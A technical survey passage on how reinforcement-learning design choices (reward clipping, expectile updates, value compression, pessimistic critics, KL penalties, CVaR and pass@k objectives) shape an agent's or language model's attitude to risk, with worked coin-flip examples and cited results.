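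When raters' choices are noisy, the formula does assign distances between outcomes, but these measure how consistently raters agree. If 90% of raters prefer 5 to nothing, the gap between the two scores is log 9, or about 2.2. If 99% prefer 11 to 10.5, because more money is plainly better, the gap is about 4.6. An agent that maximises the expected score would then value an increase from 10.5 to 11 about twice as much as an increase from 0 to 5. The scores therefore determine which gambles the agent will take, even though no rater compared any gambles.

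Showing raters only the outcomes of gambles does not help. Suppose they compare the sure 5 with one outcome of the flip and always prefer the larger amount. The flip beats the 5 half the time, so a model that scores only the action gives both options the same score, whether the prize is 6 or 11,000,000. These comparisons measure how often the flip beats the 5, not the flip's mean payoff or the raters' attitude to risk.

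To learn about a rater's attitude to risk, the designer has to describe the gamble itself and ask about it before anyone knows the outcome. Lazzati and Metelli come close to this in their work on robustness, which introduces comparisons between whole policies as a new kind of feedback. But their formula is based on the assumption that raters compare expected returns. If a rater prefers the policy that takes the sure 5, the formula again implies that the top prize is worth at most 10. A designer who also asks about a sure 11 and a sure 10.5 can discover the contradiction and then fit a utility function as well as a reward.

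## Risk attitudes in deep reinforcement learning and language-model training

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent policies and values, and it usually maximizes expected return. Neural networks train badly when rewards vary greatly in size, so engineers compress the rewards or the values, and some of these fixes change which gambles the agent accepts. In language-model training, a standard penalty term includes a risk-seeking formula, and some recent work deliberately changes the attitude to risk.

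### Clipping rewards

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play seven Atari games. Scores vary greatly between games, so during training the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which let them use one learning rate for all the games. They warned that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

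Later versions cut rewards off at −1 and 1, so the 1,600 points that eating a ghost can earn in Ms. Pac-Man count as 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) observe in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that such an agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) note in *Observe and Look Further* that in a bowling game with a single throw, knocking down one pin becomes as good as knocking down ten.

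Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 makes the agent cautious about gains. It prefers a sure reward of 5, which counts as 1, to a fair coin flip for 11 or 0, which has a clipped mean of ½. With losses, the agent gambles, because a sure loss of 5 counts as −1 while a fair flip between losing 11 and losing nothing averages −½. A loss of 1,000 also counts as only −1, so a designer can't rely on a large penalty to prevent a disaster.

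Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a safer alternative, Pop-Art, which normalises the network's training targets to mean 0 and variance 1 without changing the rewards. Whenever the normalisation changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions on the original scale stay the same. Shifting and rescaling a quantity shifts and rescales its mean in the same way, so the agent still learns expected returns.

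Many researchers also end a training episode when the agent loses a life. Pohlen and colleagues say this makes the agent risk-averse, because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. Strictly, the agent is still risk-neutral, but it faces a different problem, in which losing one life forfeits all later reward.

### Weighting surprises unequally

Q-learning moves each estimate in proportion to the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. Mihatsch and Neuneier transformed these errors rather than the return. If positive errors get a weight of k and negative errors a weight of 1 − k, the estimate stops moving when the weighted errors balance. By definition, it then equals the expectile at level k. For the coin flip the expectile is 11k, so the agent takes the sure 5 if k is below about 0.45.

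*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves this convergence for independent, bounded rewards and links it to evidence that dopamine-based learning in the brain weights positive and negative surprises differently.

This method works with one sampled transition at a time, but applying the Howard–Matheson recursion directly to single samples removes the aversion to risk. Mihatsch and Neuneier report that their algorithms converge with probability one under the usual conditions. Expectiles shift and scale with the return, so rescaling the rewards or adding potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policies.

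The resulting criterion is nested and, like nested CVaR, more cautious over many steps than its static version. At k = 0.4, the nested value of ten coin flips in a row is 44, ten times the 4.4 for one flip. The static version, which takes the expectile of the total, gives about 52 because good and bad luck partly cancel.

Shen and colleagues (2013), in a paper also called *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply a general utility function to the temporal-difference error. This effectively distorts the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. With an S-shaped function, the agent reproduces key effects of prospect theory without a separate rule for weighting probabilities.

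### Compressing values inside the Bellman update

Pohlen and colleagues wanted to avoid clipping, so they compressed the values instead of the rewards. Their agent learns Q(s, a) from the update

Q(s, a) ← E[ h( r + γ · max over a′ of h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)) ) ]

with h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The update expands the next value to its original scale, adds the reward, and compresses the result with the function h. If nothing is random, the expectation has no effect and the solution is Q = h(Q\*), where Q\* is the ordinary optimal value. Since h is increasing, the compression doesn't change how actions are ranked.

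In a random environment, the agent averages compressed values. It acts as if it replaced each chance event with its certainty equivalent under the utility function h, which is concave for gains and convex for losses. The table shows the values on the original scale, except for clipping.

| Method | Sure 5 | Flip for 11 or 0 | Sure −5 | Flip for −11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 5.5 | −5 | −5.5 |
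| Clipped rewards | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Weighted errors, k = 0.4 | 5 | 4.4 | −5 | −6.6 |
| Compressed values | 5 | 4.05 | −5 | −4.05 |

The agent with compressed values refuses a gamble with the higher mean and accepts one with the lower mean. Its risk attitude also depends on how much reward is still to come. If a guaranteed reward of 100 follows either option and γ is 1, the flip has a compressed value of 10.37 and the sure 5 has 10.35, so the agent takes the flip. Potential-based shaping changes the values of later states, so it can also change this agent's choices.

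Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments the solution might not be h(Q\*). Their proof that the update converges in such environments needs a discount factor below about 0.02, but they trained with 0.999. With a larger network, their agent still beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games, and in a test on six games it did significantly worse without the compression. Compression then became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and the record-setting Agent57 used it.

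The bias was hard to notice on Atari. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) explains that the console is deterministic by design, and that DQN's designers added randomness by starting each episode with up to 30 idle steps. High Atari scores are therefore weak evidence of how such an agent would treat a real gamble.

*General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) studies a wider class of non-linear updates. In one, the agent discounts a positive next value v to (v + 1)^γ − 1. If one action leads to a state worth 1, and another leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p and otherwise ends the episode, ordinary discounting always favours the second action. With γ = ½, the non-linear discount favours the first when p is below about 0.15. (One sentence in the paper places this reversal at large p, but the formula and the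 paper's graph place it at small p.) The update can also change choices even without randomness, because it discounts large values more steeply than small ones. The researchers present it as a design option and suggest that it may describe some human and animal choices.

A designer who wants only numerical stability can compress the values and still average on the original scale. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this with two step sizes, one for averaging random targets on the original scale and one for averaging on the logarithmic scale.

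Fitting a logarithmically compressed reward by squared error would value a coin flip between rewards of 0 and 11 at only √12 − 1 ≈ 2.46. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by predicting probabilities for a set of widely spaced values. It then averages those values on their original scale, weighted by probability, which gives about 5.5, the flip's expected reward. DreamerV3 uses this method for both rewards and returns.

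### Critics that disagree

Many algorithms for continuous control, including soft actor-critic, train two value networks, or critics, and use the lower of their estimates. Engineers adopted this rule because an agent that picks the action with the highest noisy estimate tends to pick an overestimate. The lower of two estimates equals their mean minus their standard deviation. If the critics estimate 4 and 6, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the agent uses 4.

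Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, interpret the rule as expected-utility maximisation. They treat the critics' estimates as samples from a distribution and apply the mean-variance approximation to exponential utility.

The match is loose because the algorithms subtract a standard deviation rather than a multiple of the variance. For the approximation to give 4 in the example, λ must be 2, but the exact certainty equivalent is then 4.34. If the critics estimated 4.9 and 5.1, λ would have to be 20, so a single exponential utility cannot describe the agent. The minimum of the critics' estimates is exactly the limit of the entropic criterion as λ grows without bound.

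Here, too, the uncertainty is in the agent's own estimates. Two critics trained on many flips of the coin both estimate the gamble's value at 5.5, so the minimum is 5.5 and the agent gambles. Pessimistic critics make an agent avoid what it has not learned about, but they don't make it averse to known odds.

Pessimism also discourages exploration, so Nauman and Cygan train a second, optimistic policy that seeks actions the critics disagree on. The agent explores with this policy but uses the pessimistic one for learning values and for evaluation. They tested the combination on 30 simulated control tasks with ten runs each, and report that it learned faster and had better final performance than the algorithms they compared it to.

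### The certainty equivalent inside a KL penalty

Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. The model π receives a prompt x and samples an answer y, and a reward model gives the answer a score r(x, y). To stop the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from the original, or reference, model. For each prompt the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

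where β is now the weight of this penalty instead of a weight on variance. Let Z be the mean of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, and let π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z. The KL formula from the section on exponential utility, with λ = −1/β, turns the objective into

β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*)

The best policy is therefore π\*, and its value is

β log E[exp(r/β)], with y drawn from the reference model

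This is a risk-seeking certainty equivalent. Suppose half of the reference model's answers score 11 and half score 0. At β = 10, the numbers are the same as for the earlier coin flip at λ = −0.1. The value is 6.94, and the tuned model gives an answer that scores 11 about 75% of the time.

The model controls which answer it gives, so it is not betting on luck here. But it does not control randomness that comes after the answer. Suppose the answer is a trade that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. If the developer scores the trade by what it earns, training averages over the two outcomes, and the trade counts as 5.5. The model is therefore risk-neutral about the environment, and also about which prompts arrive, since developers take a plain mean over prompts.

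Suppose the reward model's errors are normally distributed across the reference model's answers, with mean 0 and variance σ², and are independent of the true reward. Weighting answers by exp(r/β) favours overrated answers and raises the mean error to σ²/β. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the tuned model's answers score 2 points too high on average. The penalty limits this effect, but the objective does not penalise uncertainty about the score. To discourage reliance on uncertain scores, a developer could train several reward models and penalise their disagreement, as in methods that use pessimistic critics.

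### Avoiding the worst answers

A model with a good average score may still occasionally write something harmful. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) therefore trains on the CVaR of the penalised reward, G = r − β log(π/π_ref). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) extends this to a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training.

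Liu and colleagues trained their model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. A small extra network predicts the threshold in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on three tasks: giving harmless answers, writing positive film reviews and avoiding toxic text. The table below shows the CVaR of an automatic grader's scores at the α in each column heading, and higher is better.

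| Model | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained on the task | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separate ones. Describing the risk level in an untrained model's prompt was far less effective, with a harmlessness score of 0.98 at α = 0.2.

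The results support caution more strongly than they support adjusting α. On both harmlessness and toxicity, the model fixed at α = 0.1 beats the one fixed at 0.9 even when both are evaluated at α = 0.8. Caution lowers scores only on the film reviews, where the standard deviation across the five runs was about 0.25. Liu and colleagues got similar results when another language model judged the answers, but they say human evaluation is still needed.

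In principle, α should not change which policy is optimal for this objective. Under the ordinary optimum π\*, log(π\*/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z, so the penalised reward G equals β log Z for every answer, and its CVaR at any α equals its mean. CVaR never exceeds the mean, and no policy has a higher mean, so π\* is optimal at every α. The differences in the table must therefore come from models that fall short of the optimum because the network is small or the training is finite. A low α makes training improve the worst answers first.

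### Training for the best of several answers

For some tasks, only the best of several answers matters. For example, a programmer can sample k solutions, run the tests and keep one that passes. The objective for such tasks is max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, max@k equals pass@k, the probability that at least one answer is correct.

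Max@k, the expected best reward among k attempts, is risk-seeking. A 1% chance of a reward of 11 is worth 0.11 with one attempt but 6.97 with 100, which is more than a guaranteed reward of 5. Favoring risk is justified as long as the user can actually keep the best result.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives unbiased gradient estimates for max@k, which lets developers train for it directly. The obvious method credits all k answers in a group with the group's highest reward. If four answers score 11, 0, 0 and 0, each gets credit for 11, so training also reinforces the three bad answers. *RSPO* (2025) calls this problem "hitchhiking". An alternative is to credit each answer with the amount by which it raises the group's maximum, which gives 11 to the first answer and 0 to the others.

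*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an exponential objective instead, with a risk parameter that corresponds to λ = −2. With rewards of 0 and 1, each of these objectives rises with the model's success rate p on any single prompt, but they differ in how they divide effort between prompts. The table shows how much each objective gains per unit of improvement in p.

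| Current success rate | Expected reward | Entropic, λ = −2 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.47 | almost 0 |

Optimizing pass@8 puts nearly all the effort into hard problems and does little to make the model reliable on the others. The exponential objective favors hard problems less strongly, which fits the paper's finding that its parameter setting balances pass@1 against pass@k. None of the schedules tested for changing the parameter during training, such as starting high and lowering it, gave a better pass@1 than the fixed value.

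The objectives can also conflict when the model cannot distinguish between two kinds of prompt. Suppose the right answer is A for 80% of the prompts and B for the rest. Always answering A gives a pass@1 and a pass@2 of 80%. Answering A 80% of the time and B otherwise raises pass@2 to 84% but lowers pass@1 to 68%. Two coordinated answers, one A and one B, would always include the right one, but independent samples from one policy cannot guarantee this. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) states the problem more generally, using a utility for the whole set of answers, such as the maximum.

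All of this assumes there is a reliable way to identify the best answer. Thorough unit tests often provide one. If the answer is selected using a reward model with random errors, a larger k also raises the chance of selecting an answer whose score is too high.
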